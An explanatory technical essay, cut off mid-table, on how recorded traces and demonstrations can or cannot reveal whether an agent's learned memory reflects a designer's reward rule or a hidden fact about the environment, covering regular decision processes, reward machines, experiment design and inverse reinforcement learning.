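Recent algorithms also let an agent learn without working out whether its memory is about the world or about a designer's wishes. *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* (Kar, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) lets both observations and rewards depend on the whole history, and trains an agent's memory and policy together to maximize reward. Its example is a chatbot, for which a user's "yes" has no clear meaning without the earlier conversation. Across five tasks, the method did better than two that train the memory to predict observations.

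The reply assumes, though, that the agent will keep the same sensors, actions and surroundings. Suppose the robot on three squares gains an action: in the hallway, it can accept a full cup from a colleague. If the designer wants coffee, as in model B, the robot can now take the cup straight to the office and earn 1 with probability 0.8. If the designer wants the robot to visit the machine, as in model A, the same trip earns nothing, and the best policy is still to visit the machine first. Both models fit every trace recorded before the colleague offered the cup, but their best policies now differ.

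## What can traces from one fixed policy leave undecided?

No policy can produce traces that tell a designer's rule apart from a hidden fact that affects only reward. Other explanations can't be told apart only because the agent never did something it could have done. In Hyde and Santos's coffee task, for example, trips past the coffee machine could not show whether the coffee mattered, however many the agent made, but one trip by another route could.

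*Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (Murjani and Patel, 2026) gives a procedure for detecting such ties. Given two models and a behaviour policy, it decides whether any amount of data from that policy could distinguish the models, and it can also find an experiment that would. The paper's opening example is a freight planner who believes that lateness persists, and so avoids a shipping lane for one period after each late delivery on it. The records include many shipments on the lane and many late deliveries, but no shipment sent just after a late one, so they don't show whether the planner's belief is true.

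### Regular decision processes

Both models must be regular decision processes, which Brafman and De Giacomo (2019) introduced in *Regular Decision Processes*. In these models, the next observation and the reward can depend on the whole history, but only through the state of a finite automaton. Brafman and De Giacomo give the examples of a car that is more likely to skid if it has rained with no sunshine since, and a robot that should earn a reward for delivering coffee only if its owner asked for it. The same kind of automaton can hold both the transition memory needed for the car and the reward memory needed for the robot.

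In Murjani and Patel's version, a regular decision process has these parts:

- a finite set of automaton states, *Q*
- a start state, *q*₀
- a transition function *δ*(*q*, *a*, *o*), which returns the next automaton state after action *a* and observation *o*
- a table *e*(*q*, *a*), which gives the probability of each observation when the agent takes action *a* in state *q*

Because the reward counts as part of the observation, "office, reward 1" and "office, reward 0" are two different observations.

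These models allow random outcomes, unlike the machines of Wu and colleagues. *Provably Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning in Regular Decision Processes* (Cipollone, Jonsson and colleagues, 2023) writes the cookie domain as one of these models, using the same four memory states as the domain's perfect machine.

### Odds that never move

The likelihood of a history *h* under a model *M* is the product of the probabilities that *M* gives to the observations:

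*L*_M(*h*) = ∏ₜ *e*(*q*ₜ, *a*ₜ)(*o*ₜ)

Here *q*ₜ is the automaton state reached by the earlier part of the history. The formula leaves out the policy's probabilities because they are the same whichever model is true. Two models are equivalent under a policy if they give the same likelihood to every history that the policy can produce.

Suppose someone begins with weights *w* and *w′* on two such models, *M* and *M′*. After any history that the models consider possible, the odds between them are

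*w* *L*_M(*h*) / *w′* *L*_M′(*h*) = *w* / *w′*

The two likelihoods cancel, so the odds stay at their starting value at every sample size. Murjani and Patel verified this result in the proof checker Lean. In practice, someone who sees the odds staying still in a single run cannot tell whether the data are uninformative or the evidence is just accumulating slowly.

A policy that gives every action a nonzero probability after every history can produce every history that the models allow. Two models that are equivalent under such a policy are equivalent under all policies. So if unlimited data from one policy cannot distinguish two models but data from another policy can, the first policy must give some action zero probability after some history.

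### A maze where visiting every state is not enough

A policy can visit every state of the automaton and still leave out something important, as the T-maze shows. In the usual version, which Deb and colleagues describe, an agent starts at one end of a corridor, where a cue shows whether the goal is above or below the junction at the far end. The corridor squares all look the same, so the agent has to remember the cue.

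Murjani and Patel reduce this to two actions, "wait" and "run". The first observation is "left" or "right" with equal probability, whatever the agent does. If the agent waits after that, it again sees "left" or "right" at random. If it runs, it reaches the far end of the corridor, and the two models make different predictions:

- The cue model has three states: a start state, one for having first seen "left" and one for having first seen "right". It predicts that running will show the first observation again.
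- The blind model has one state. It predicts that running will show "left" or "right" at random.

For an agent that first waits and sees "left", the likelihoods are:

| Second action | Second observation | Cue model | Blind model |
|---|---|---|---|
| wait | left | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| wait | right | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| run | left | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| run | right | 0 | 1/4 |

Now suppose the behaviour policy always waits. It visits both of the cue model's memory states, each half the time, but its traces can't separate the models because they agree about what happens when it waits. A single run that took an action where the models disagree would either double the odds in favour of the cue model or rule it out. Covering the pasts and the actions separately may not be enough to separate models of this kind, because the policy has to take the right action after the right past.

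### Searching for a disagreement

Comparing the likelihoods of all possible histories would take time that grows exponentially with their length. Murjani and Patel instead run both automata side by side. The combined machine, called the product automaton, has a pair of states (*q*, *q′*), one from each model, and the same actions and observations update both. The search works as follows:

1. List the actions that the behaviour policy ever takes.
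2. Put the pair of start states in a queue.
3. Take the first pair from the queue and compare the two models' predictions for each listed action. If any prediction differs, stop and report the pair and the action.
4. Otherwise, follow each listed action and each possible observation to the next pair, and add any new pairs to the queue.
5. Return to step 3. If the queue is empty, report that no data from this policy can separate the models.

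In the T-maze, the search begins with the pair made up of the cue model's start state and the blind model's only state. Both states predict an even chance of "left" and "right". The two observations lead to two new pairs, and in both, the models make the same predictions about waiting. More waiting leads back to the same pairs, so the search ends and returns that the models are equivalent under the policy. If we add running to the list, the search stops at the pair in which the cue model has recorded "left", and returns running there as the missing experiment.

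The method works because the two likelihoods are products of the same factors until the first disagreement. At that point at least one observation has different probabilities, so the history up to and including it has different likelihoods. If the policy can never reach a disagreement, the factors never differ. Searching directly for histories with different likelihoods would be harder, because different factors can give the same product, as with ½ × ⅔ and ⅓ × 1.

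The running time is at most proportional to the product of the numbers of state pairs, actions and observations, however long the histories are. Murjani and Patel compared the procedure with a brute-force check on 3,700 pairs of models, 2,500 of them random and 1,200 built to be equivalent, and the answers always agreed. Certifying that two models were equivalent took less than five seconds with about a million state pairs.

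The simple version assumes that the policy can take the same actions after every history. The freight planner breaks this assumption because it uses the lane at most times but never just after a late delivery. The search then also has to track which actions the policy allows, which it can do if a finite automaton can determine them. For the planner, that automaton would only need to record whether the last delivery on the lane was late.

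### Results on four environments

Murjani and Patel applied the procedure to the T-maze and to three environments taken or adapted from Abadi and Brafman's *Learning and Solving Regular Decision Processes* (2020). Two of these are bandits, tasks in which an agent repeatedly chooses one of several arms and each arm gives a reward with some probability.

| Environment | What depends on the past | Behaviour policy | Chance of a separating history under a changed policy |
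|---|---|---|---|
| T-maze | what the agent sees after running | always wait | 1/2 |
| Rotating bandit | the arms' chances of paying, which shift after each win | always play the first arm | 245/512 |
| Cheat bandit | whether a secret sequence has unlocked the rewards | never play the third arm | 1/9 |
| Rotating maze | which way each move takes the agent | never move | 1/8 |

In all four cases, the search reported that data from the behaviour policy could never separate the two candidate models. The last column gives the probability that a run of two to four steps would separate them if the policy sometimes took the missing action. The environments are small simulations, and each policy was missing an action, so the results do not show how often real recordings have such gaps.

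Cipollone and colleagues prove how much recorded data their algorithm, RegORL, needs to learn a regular decision process. The amount is inversely proportional to a number *μ*₀, which measures how differently the recorded runs continue from different automaton states. The guarantee assumes that *μ*₀ is above zero. Murjani and Patel calculated that *μ*₀ is zero in the T-maze and both bandits, so the guarantee does not cover them. The rotating maze meets the assumption only trivially, because an agent that never moves can reach just one state at each time step, which leaves no two states to compare.

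This weakens the guarantee less than it seems to, because the theorem about recovering the whole automaton also assumes that the behaviour policy sometimes takes each action in every state, and none of the four policies does.

### Choosing the missing experiment

To plan an experiment, Murjani and Patel score each sequence of actions *α* by its expected information gain, the average amount by which the results would reduce uncertainty about which model is right:

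gain(*α*) = *H*(before) − Σₕ *P*(*h* | *α*) *H*(after *h*)

*H* is the entropy of the probabilities assigned to the models. It is zero when one model has probability 1 and, for two models, highest when both are equally likely.

A greedy planner saves time by choosing only the best next action, but this fails on the Cheat bandit. Playing the second arm and then the third unlocks the rewards. Until then, the two models predict the same payoffs for every arm, so no single action offers any gain. The planner breaks the tie by taking whichever arm comes first in its list. It therefore keeps playing the first arm if the list runs from first to third, or the third arm if the list is reversed, and never completes the sequence.

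An exhaustive planner that looks three steps ahead compares all 27 sequences and finds the right one: the second arm, the third arm, then any arm to see whether it gives a reward. The number of sequences grows exponentially with their length, but searching the product automaton gives the required length in advance. On the rotating maze, the greedy planner succeeded with one ordering of the actions and failed with the other.

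Taking the neglected action more often does not reliably help either. Suppose a policy plays the third arm with probability *p* and divides the rest equally between the other two. Its first two plays complete the secret sequence with probability *p*(1 − *p*)/2. This probability peaks at 1/8 when *p* is one half and falls to zero when *p* is 1, because a policy that always plays the third arm never plays the second.

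Random exploration worked as well as designed experiments in the four environments above, where the necessary sequences were short. To see what happens with longer ones, Murjani and Patel built corridors in which the models disagree only about the result of a probe in the last room. With two actions to choose from, a random policy makes *d* correct choices in a row with a probability of about 1 in 2^*d*, while a designed experiment makes them every time. With 25 runs for each corridor, the average evidence was:

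| Steps needed | Random exploration | Designed experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.49 | 15.05 |
| 4 | 3.43 | 15.05 |
| 6 | 1.51 | 15.05 |
| 8 | 0.39 | 15.05 |

The figures are base-10 logarithms of the odds the data give for one model over the other. At eight steps, random exploration gives odds of about 2.5 to 1, while the designed experiment gives about 10¹⁵ to 1.

A compromise is to replay a known route to some automaton state and then act at random. At eight steps, this produces a separating history about 12% of the time, compared with 0.4% for purely random actions. It would not help in the T-maze, where the agent already reaches every state.

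Abadi and Brafman had already seen the same weakness in their own learning algorithm. With random samples, it did reasonably well in most of their domains but poorly on the Cheat bandit. They think this was because too few samples followed the secret sequence. Patrol tasks are likely to cause the same difficulty, because a robot that moves at random seldom visits four places in the right order, so its traces may contain few of the rewards that would reveal the order.

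### Which kinds of memory can an experiment separate?

The search can find an experiment that distinguishes memory needed only for reward from memory that also affects transitions. In the earlier example, a robot on squares A, B and C earns a reward at C only if it has been to A. It starts at B, its run ends at C, and B now has a locked side door. In one model, visiting A affects only the reward, while in the other it also unlocks the door.

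If the recorded robot only ever moved left and right, the two models fit its traces equally well. Once "push the door" is added to the list of actions, a search can look for an experiment that tells them apart. The search starts with the robot at B, where both models predict that a push will leave the door shut. It then checks the squares on either side, and then B again after the robot has visited A. There the models predict different results for a push, so the experiment is to go left, go right and push the door.

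If the door opens, the robot's sensors must be missing some environment state. If it stays shut, the second model is wrong, though other hidden facts remain possible. Because rewards count as observations, the search may also find a disagreement only in the reward, so anyone looking for transition memory needs to check which part of the prediction differs.

Such a check matters because transition memory can look a lot like a patrol. Corazza, Kaminskyi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning*, simulate a treatment in which an agent must visit gene sites in the order 1, 2, 1, 4. Until the agent completes the sequence, the patient's symptoms worsen with probability 0.75 at each step without medicine, and afterwards they improve with the same probability. The reward depends only on the current step, so the automaton's memory of the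 sites is entirely compensating.

Their algorithm learns the sequence from events that are possible only before or only after the change, such as a spontaneous recovery. Its guarantee assumes that, for every wrong automaton, the agent can reach an episode that contradicts it. But traces from a fixed policy that never completed the sequence would contain no spontaneous recoveries, and an automaton with no memory of the sites would fit them perfectly.

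The search cannot distinguish a designer's rule from a hidden fact that affects only reward. Suppose that in one model A switches on a parts dispenser, and in another a manager wants A inspected. Written as regular decision processes, the two models have the same states, transitions and probabilities, because the definition does not record whether a state belongs to the building or to the manager's wishes. The search pairs each state with its copy in the other model and reports that the models are equivalent, even if the list includes everything the robot can do.

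A regular decision process can be rewritten as a partially observable one, and Brafman and De Giacomo prove that the reverse is also possible if a finite automaton can compute every hidden variable from the observable history. They see not having to guess the hidden variables as an advantage, but someone asking about the designer's intent needs to know whether such a variable exists in the world.

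We can therefore find out what kind of tie we have by running the search twice, once with the recorded actions and once with all the robot's actions. If the models are equivalent for the recorded actions but not for all the robot's actions, a different policy could separate them. This would be the result for the robot that never reached the office without coffee. If they are equivalent for all its actions, no policy can separate them. This is the result when a carpet covers every approach to the stairs, and in the dispenser and manager examples.

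### What the search needs to be given

Someone has to specify both models before the search begins, and the answer applies only to that pair, so a third model might also fit the data. Murjani and Patel leave open how to decide whether traces identify one model within a whole class. In a separate analysis, they could compare every possible automaton only up to five states. A patrol with four stops on the 12 by 9 office grid could need 432 states, because each state has to record the robot's position and its progress.

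The method also requires finite sets of observations and rewards, which excludes continuous sensor readings and rewards. If the behaviour policy is unknown, the procedure lists the actions that appear in the traces, so it may treat a rare action as one the policy never takes.

Probabilities estimated from data cause another problem. Two estimates of the same probability almost always differ slightly, so an exact comparison would nearly always report a disagreement. Murjani and Patel therefore ignore differences up to a tolerance *τ*. If every estimate is within *η* of the truth and every real disagreement includes a difference of at least *γ*, the search gives the right answer whenever

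2*η* < *τ* < *γ* − 2*η*

Such a tolerance exists only if *η* is less than a quarter of *γ*. In the corridors, with 600 runs for each model, the largest errors were between 0.07 and 0.10, and the real differences were 0.5. Every tolerance tried within the range worked. With a tolerance above the range, the search classified two different models as equivalent. If the past has only a slight effect on what happens next, *γ* is small, so the estimates need far more data.

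Those 600 runs came from a policy that covered every room. If a policy never takes the missing action, its traces cannot be used to estimate the probabilities of that action's results. The models' predictions for the experiment then have to come from another source, such as someone who knows how the door works.

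## What changes when the automaton is inferred from someone's behaviour?

The methods described so far learn from traces of an agent performing a task, and these traces often include the rewards. Sometimes nobody has written down a reward, and the only evidence is the behaviour of a person, an animal or a program. Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that this demonstrator chooses well or nearly so, and looks for a reward that would make the recorded choices near optimal.

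Stuart Russell proposed inverse reinforcement learning in 1998. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments* (Choi and Kim, 2011) quotes his version, in which the learner has a model of the environment and measurements of the agent's behaviour and sensory inputs. Choi and Kim complain that most later algorithms assume an "omniscient agent", which sees the full environment state. The assumption matters here because people's behaviour depends on what they know as well as what they want.

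Even an omniscient demonstrator's behaviour does not fix the reward. If every reward is zero, every policy is optimal. There is also a less trivial ambiguity, which *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out as a theorem. Take any function Φ of the state and add

Φ(*s*) − *β* E[Φ(*s′*)]

to the reward, where *β* is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. Over a whole run, these additions cancel on average except for Φ at the starting state, which the demonstrator can't influence. The best policy therefore stays the same, however much data the learner has.

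### A policy indexed by history

Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay extended the problem to reward machines in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies*. "Partially observed" in the title means that the learner sees environment states, actions and labels, but not the rewards or the machine's state. The demonstrator knows both the full environment state and the machine state.

The demonstrator's policy is *π*(*a* | *s*, *u*), the probability of action *a* in environment state *s* and machine state *u*. It maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness, so it favours better actions without ever ruling out the others. Since the learner can't see *u*, it uses the sequence of labels so far, *σ*, and records how the demonstrator acts in each state after each sequence. Shehab and colleagues call this record a prefix tree policy:

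*π*_tree(*a* | *s*, *σ*) = *π*(*a* | *s*, *u*(*σ*))

Here *u*(*σ*) is the machine state after reading *σ*. Their version of the patrol takes place on a grid of 16 squares divided into four rooms. After the robot passes through squares labelled A, A, A, B and C, the machine is in the state for "go to D next". The learner sees the squares, their letters and the robot's moves, but has to infer the machine state.

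Two reward machines are policy-equivalent in an environment if their optimal policies produce the same prefix tree policy. A learner can't distinguish such machines from behaviour in that environment, so at best it can recover a machine that is policy-equivalent to the true one.

### Lemma 1 and the search

The method rests on a short result, Lemma 1. If the demonstrator acts differently in the same state after two label sequences, those sequences must lead to different machine states:

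*π*_tree(*a* | *s*, *σ*) ≠ *π*_tree(*a* | *s*, *σ′*) implies *u*(*σ*) ≠ *u*(*σ′*)

This follows because, if both sequences led to the same machine state, the policy would have the same two inputs, *s* and *u*, and would return the same probabilities. For example, a patrolling robot in room B heads for C if it has been to A, and for A if it hasn't, so the machine must be in a different state in each case.

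The learner collects every pair of sequences that the lemma separates. It then passes them to a satisfiability solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that meet a list of logical constraints. Each variable stands for a possible transition, such as "label B takes the machine from state 1 to state 2". The constraints are:

- Each machine state has exactly one successor for each label.
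- No separated pair of sequences ends in the same machine state.
- Once a label has brought the machine into a state, repeating that label does not move it out again.

The search starts with one machine state and adds another whenever the solver finds no solution. Once the structure is finished, a standard inverse reinforcement learning method fits rewards to it.

With sequences of up to six labels, the solver found six machines for the patrol. All were the true four-state machine with its three later states renamed, which can be done in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways. The constraint on repeated labels was optional here, but it cut the number of separated pairs from 168,341 to 7,264.

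Shehab and colleagues also prove an upper bound on how long the sequences need to be. If the environment has |*S*| states and the true machine has at most *u*_max, knowing the demonstrator's policy for all sequences up to length |*S*| × *u*_max² guarantees a policy-equivalent machine. When the true machine and a candidate run side by side, the environment state and the two machine states have at most |*S*| × *u*_max² combinations, so a longer sequence must repeat one. Cutting out the loop leaves a shorter sequence that ends in the same combination, so any mistake the long sequence would expose also shows up in the short one. For the patrol, the bound is 16 × 4² = 256 labels, though six were enough.

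### When the same state is only the same observation

The proof of Lemma 1 assumes that the policy depends only on *s* and *u*. A demonstrator with limited senses also acts on its belief about the part of the world it can't see. If *b* denotes this belief together with the current observation, the policy becomes *π*(*a* | *b*, *u*). Different actions after two histories then show only that the pairs (*b*, *u*) differ, which can happen when the beliefs differ but the machine state *u* is the same.

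The cookie domain makes a good test. Suppose a demonstrator there wants only to eat cookies and always tries the blue room first. It is standing in a hallway cell from which the orange room, with its button, is up, the blue room is left and the green room is right. What it sees is the same each time:

| What has happened | What the demonstrator believes | Next move |
|---|---|---|
| It has not pressed the button | there is no cookie | up |
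| It has pressed the button | blue or green room, equally likely | left |
| It has pressed the button and found the blue room empty | green room | right |

If a learner given these traces treats the observation as the state, the three histories produce three different moves in the same "state", so Lemma 1 separates every pair of them. The learner therefore needs at least three machine states, because a two-state machine would have to put two of the histories in the same state and predict the same move for both.

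Three states are enough for this demonstrator, and they match the three-state machine that Toro Icarte and colleagues drew for acting optimally. The reward is 1 for eating a cookie and 0 otherwise, which needs only one state. The other two states record what the demonstrator knows about the cookie, which is compensating memory. A reader who mistook the machine for a goal would think the demonstrator wanted to press the button, inspect the blue room and inspect the green room in turn, repeatedly.

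A less regular demonstrator would make things worse. If it sometimes tried the green room first and found it empty, it would know that the cookie was in the blue room. If it also favoured better actions only in proportion to their value, as the theory assumes, it would then move left more reliably than when the blue room had only an even chance of holding the cookie. The learner would use that difference in probabilities to separate a fourth state, giving it all four memory states of the perfect machine.

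The solver turns any dependence of behaviour on the past into machine states, whether it comes from a goal, a belief or a habit. The search would not reveal which of these produced the states, because the solver uses neither the environment's transition probabilities nor the assumption that the demonstrator acts well.

The lemma can also fail when the demonstrator sees the full state but the recording omits part of it. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), a survey, distinguishes the problem of a learner who sees only part of the demonstration from that of an expert who sees only part of the world. Someone fetching coffee can see whether the cup is full. If the traces record only positions, they show the person sometimes heading for the coffee machine and sometimes for the office from the same square, so Lemma 1 separates two machine states. A person with orders to visit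 the coffee machine's square would produce the same two states.

A demonstrator's actions depend on the goal, but they still can't distinguish a designer's rule from a hidden fact that affects only reward if the recorded events fully determine that fact. Both models then have the same best policies. The actions can distinguish them when the hidden fact has some other cause. For example, if a colleague sometimes fills the cup off camera, a person who wants coffee will skip the machine on those trips, and the positions recorded beforehand will not explain why.

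### Goals that leave no mark on behaviour

The machine inferred from the cookie demonstrator's behaviour is too large. An inferred machine can also be too small, because the converse of Lemma 1 is false. A demonstrator may act identically in two machine states that mean very different things to it.

Shehab and colleagues found this in a task with three coloured blocks and three piles, which allow 60 arrangements. The robot should build arrangement *a* and then arrangement *b* without passing through a bad arrangement, *d*. If it succeeds, it earns a reward of 1 at every step from then on. If it passes through *d*, it gets 0.2 immediately and nothing afterwards. The true machine has four states, including one final state for success and one for failure.

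After the robot succeeds or fails, its actions no longer affect its reward, so it moves at random and its behaviour looks the same in both final states. With a limit of four states, the solver found more than 1,000 consistent machines, and it also found a consistent machine with a limit of three. Three states can only work if success and failure share one, because the two earlier stages of the task each need their own.

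The smaller machine needs different rewards. The discount factor is 0.9, so a reward of 1 at every step, starting with the step that completes the task, is worth 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. A single reward of 10 on completion would give the robot the same incentive, and the machine would not need to remember how the task ended. This is the same freedom in choosing rewards that the function Φ gives. In this example, the robot's behaviour can't show whether the designer wants the finished stack to keep earning reward or to earn it only once.

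Limited data leave further ties between machines. In a version of the method for finite demonstrations, the learner estimates the policy by counting actions. For a simpler task with three arrangements in order, 1,000 runs of 20 steps left 24 consistent machines, and a million runs left only the true one and a copy with its states renamed. For the task with the bad arrangement, even a million runs left two different machines, each with two ways of naming its states. The two machines differ in whether reaching *d* ends the task once the robot has built *a*. The robot moves at random after *d*, so it rarely produces the sequences that would distinguish them.

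Shehab and colleagues also applied the method to 200 recordings of thirsty mice in a dark maze, each 22 steps long, and obtained a two-state machine. The fit was weak, since the policy implied by the learned reward was at a distance of 2.66 from the mice's estimated policy, compared with 2.97 for purely random movement. It is also hard to say what the second state means. A mouse may behave differently because it has drunk, or because it has learned where the water is. If the full environment state includes the animal's body, memory that tracks thirst also makes up for unseen environment state.

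### Modelling what the demonstrator believes

Choi and Kim assume the opposite. Their demonstrator can't see the environment state, but its reward depends only on that state and the action. The learner is given the transition and observation probabilities, so it can compute from the recorded actions and observations what a rational demonstrator would believe at each step. It then looks for a reward that makes the actions optimal given those beliefs.

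The two-door tiger problem, which Shi and colleagues also used, shows how much memory unseen state can explain. In Choi and Kim's version, listening has a reward of −1 and is right 85% of the time, while opening the tiger's door has a reward of −100 and opening the other door 10. After hearing the tiger on the left once, the agent is 85% sure it is there, and opening the right-hand door has an expected payoff of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. After hearing it on the left twice, the agent is 97% sure and the expected payoff is about 6.7. So the agent listens again after the first observation and opens the right-hand door after the second, although the two observations are the same.

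Applying Lemma 1 to observations would put this difference into the reward machine. Choi and Kim put it into the belief, and one unchanging reward explains both actions. In some of their experiments, the learner starts from the demonstrator's policy written as an automaton, with an action at each state and a transition for each observation. The automaton has 5 states for the tiger problem and 18 for a maze in which the agent must ask a priest the way to heaven. The reward needs no memory in either problem.

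In four of the five problems tested, the best policy under the learned reward scored as well as the demonstrator's policy on the true reward. But many different rewards can lead to an equally good policy. Choi and Kim show that in the tiger problem, cutting the reward for opening the correct door from 10 to 5.68 leaves the best policy unchanged, while a numerically smaller change, which gives the agent a reward of about 3 for listening, alters it.

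For the cookie demonstrator, their approach gives the right answer. The three histories lead to three beliefs, so a reward of 1 for eating a cookie is enough. The approach fails on the patrol. If the robot can see its position and nothing is hidden, its belief when in room B is the same whether or not it has been to A, but its next move depends on whether it has. A reward that depends only on position and action can make both moves optimal only if they tie, as they do when every reward is zero. The analyst could get a good fit by adding "has been to A" to the hidden state, but that would only relabel the designer's rule as a fact about the world.

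### Scoring whole reward machines

Topper, Velasquez and Atia, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, keep the omniscient demonstrator but replace hard constraints with probabilities. For a candidate reward machine *R*, they assume that the demonstrator picks action *a* in state *s* after label sequence *λ* with probability

*P*(*a* | *s*, *λ*, *R*) = exp(*α* *Q*(*s*, *λ*, *a*, *R*)) / Σₐ′ exp(*α* *Q*(*s*, *λ*, *a′*, *R*))

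*Q* is the best long-run reward available after taking the action, and *α* sets how reliably the demonstrator picks good actions. Multiplying these probabilities over the traces gives the machine's likelihood. A prior favours machines in which most labels leave the machine's state unchanged and give no reward. The program then makes random changes to a machine, keeping those that raise the combined score from likelihood and prior, and occasionally those that lower it. It returns the best machine it has visited.

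The values *Q* depend on how the environment works, so a machine scores well only if the demonstrator's moves would lead to reward under it. That is a stricter test than the solver's, but a machine can still pass it in the cookie example by rewarding the demonstrator for pressing the button, then for entering the blue room, then for entering the green one. Topper and colleagues also fix the number of machine states in advance, and in their experiments they set it to the true number. Someone who chose the number by how well the machine explained the cookie traces would reject one state and move towards three.

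They tested the method on three small grids. The new agent, trained on the inferred reward, earned as much as the demonstrator in one (1.0) and more in the other two (0.68 against 0.55, and 2.0 against 1.37), because the demonstrator acted with some noise and the new agent didn't. These scores come from the same grids as the demonstrations, where an automaton that wrongly treated hidden environment state as part of the goal would do equally well. In one grid, the agent has to reach a recharging station and, if it has stepped in water, must first dry off with a towel. The state includes only the agent's position. Anyone who wants the charger kept dry cares about whether the agent is wet, so the part of the inferred automaton that tracks wetness is compensating memory, although the method treats it as part of the reward.

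### Allowing for both causes

We can repair Lemma 1 by comparing histories that leave the demonstrator with the same belief *b*, not just the same observation. If the demonstrator's policy is *π*(*a* | *b*, *u*) and the demonstrator acts differently after two such histories, then *u* must differ. The original one-line proof still works with *b* in place of *s*.

Suppose the cookie eater has promised someone to look into the green room after every cookie, before pressing the button again. Back in the hallway after eating a cookie in the blue room, it goes to the green room, although it knows that there is no cookie anywhere. Once it has looked there and returned to the hallway, it goes to the button. Its belief is the same both times, so the repaired lemma separates the two histories, and the reward machine gets a second state for the promise and none for the cookie's location. In the table,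 "three or four" depends on whether the demonstrator ever tries the green room first:

| Approach | What the policy depends on | Machine states for the cookie eater without the promise | Machine states for the patrol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shehab and colleagues | state and machine state | three or four | four |
| Choi and Kim | belief | none needed | no useful reward |
| Repaired lemma | belief and machine state | one | four |

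Published methods address parts of this problem. *Task-Guided IRL in POMDPs that Scales* (Djeumou, Ellis and colleagues, 2023) combines partial observability with a task written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. But a person gives the learner the task as side information, so the method does not have to infer whether the demonstrator cares about the order.

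The repair also requires the learner's model to include every hidden fact that affects the demonstrator's choices. If its model of the office leaves out the cup, two histories that seem to give the same belief will still lead to different moves, and the learner will encode the cup in the reward machine. The learner also needs a model of how the demonstrator forms beliefs. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025), a thesis, relaxes part of this requirement by considering agents whose observation probabilities are unknown to the learner.

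Mistaken beliefs are harder to deal with. Someone might always drive a robot over square A before collecting parts at C because they wrongly believe that a plate at A switches the dispenser on. A learner who knows that the plate does nothing, and assumes that the demonstrator knows this too, can explain the detour only as a wish to visit A. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the assumption that people's beliefs match the true probabilities "a strong identifying assumption". If that assumption is false, the estimated rewards can be wrong even when the model fits the behaviour perfectly.

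The same paper describes a case where researchers could infer beliefs instead of goals. Professional tennis players presumably want to win, so their choices of where to serve reveal what they believe about their chances. Behaviour can identify beliefs when the goal is known, or narrow down the goal when the beliefs are known, but neither is known for the robot's driver.

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) accepts this and has a more modest aim. It treats the reward as part of the agent's model of the world, which behaviour only partly identifies, and works out which actions the agent might take in a new situation, given all the world models that remain possible. If someone announced that the plate had been disconnected, the driver's possible actions would include both going straight to C and going by way of A.

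## What evidence beyond the traces could settle the matter?

If a designer's rule and a hidden fact leave identical traces, someone can still tell them apart by measuring the hidden fact, changing it independently of the recorded events, or asking the designer. For the coffee robot, this could mean putting a sensor in the tray, filling or emptying the tray by hand, reading the program that computes the reward, or questioning the person who set the task. Below, the coffee explanation is that the reward depends on what is in the tray, and the visit explanation is that it depends on the robot having been to the coffee machine.

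No published study appears to have used any of this evidence to decide between two such explanations of a learned automaton's memory. Wu and colleagues come closest, with their separate machines for rewards and transitions, but they work only from traces. Several related experiments help show what each kind of evidence can do and how it can mislead.

### Adding a sensor

Suppose an engineer fits a scale under the tray and adds its output to the robot's observations. The robot records new traces, and a method that adds states only when needed learns a new automaton from them. This automaton should have one state if the coffee explanation is right, because position and weight now predict the reward, and two if the visit explanation is right.

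The same test would work in the cookie domain. *Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that an agent that sees the whole environment does not need a reward machine to know which room holds the cookie. But the search by Toro Icarte and colleagues uses only labels, so the labels would have to include the cookie's location.

The test also requires some cases in which the machine has been visited but the tray holds no coffee, or the reverse. If every visit fills the tray and nothing else does, the scale also records the visit perfectly, and the memory disappears under either explanation. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (Tao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of the game Battleship in which an observation replaces memory in this way. An agent fires at squares on a grid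 to sink hidden ships, and it sees a board with all its earlier hits and misses. The board makes further memory unnecessary, although it displays only the agent's past and not the ships.

An unreliable coffee machine would therefore help. Suppose it fills the cup nine times out of ten, and the person in the office forgets to press the reward button one time in five. About one visit to the machine in ten then leads to an arrival at the office with an empty tray. The probability of a reward on such an arrival is 0.8 under the visit explanation and zero under the coffee explanation. Each empty-tray arrival without a reward is therefore five times as likely under the coffee explanation, so three of them multiply the odds in its favour by 125. A single reward for an empty tray would rule it out.

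A faulty sensor can have the opposite effect. If the scale sometimes misses a full cup, knowing about the visit still helps predict the reward, so the automaton keeps its second state even if only coffee matters. It might also keep the state because of some other unseen fact, such as whether the coffee is hot. And a good fit to the rewards does not prove that a sensor works. In an example from *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* (2022), the robot may bring either coffee or water to the office, and its sensor detects coffee where there is water. A reward machine that uses the wrong label still reproduces every reward.

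Testing directly whether the past still helps to predict the reward is safer than checking whether the agent performs better with the sensor. Tao and colleagues call an environment "memory improvable" if agents with more information about the state do better, other things being roughly equal. But in simulated robot-control tasks, they found that agents with recurrent networks and some measurements hidden often outperformed memoryless agents that saw everything. The type of network also had a large effect.

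If nobody can fit a scale, an indirect sign of the tray's weight, such as how fast the battery drains, may help. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (2025) studies environments in which an unseen context affects both rewards and transitions. Recorded data alone do not determine the expected rewards in these environments, but the paper's method can recover them from observable proxies for the context if the proxies carry enough information about it.

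### Setting the tray by hand

Waiting for the coffee machine to fail is slow. A colleague can instead change what is in the tray without changing where the robot has been. This gives four kinds of trip:

| Tray on arrival | Machine visited? | How to arrange it | Reward if coffee matters | Reward if the visit matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| full | yes | make an ordinary trip | 1 | 1 |
| full | no | add a full cup in the hallway | 1 | 0 |
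| empty | yes | remove the cup in the hallway | 0 | 1 |
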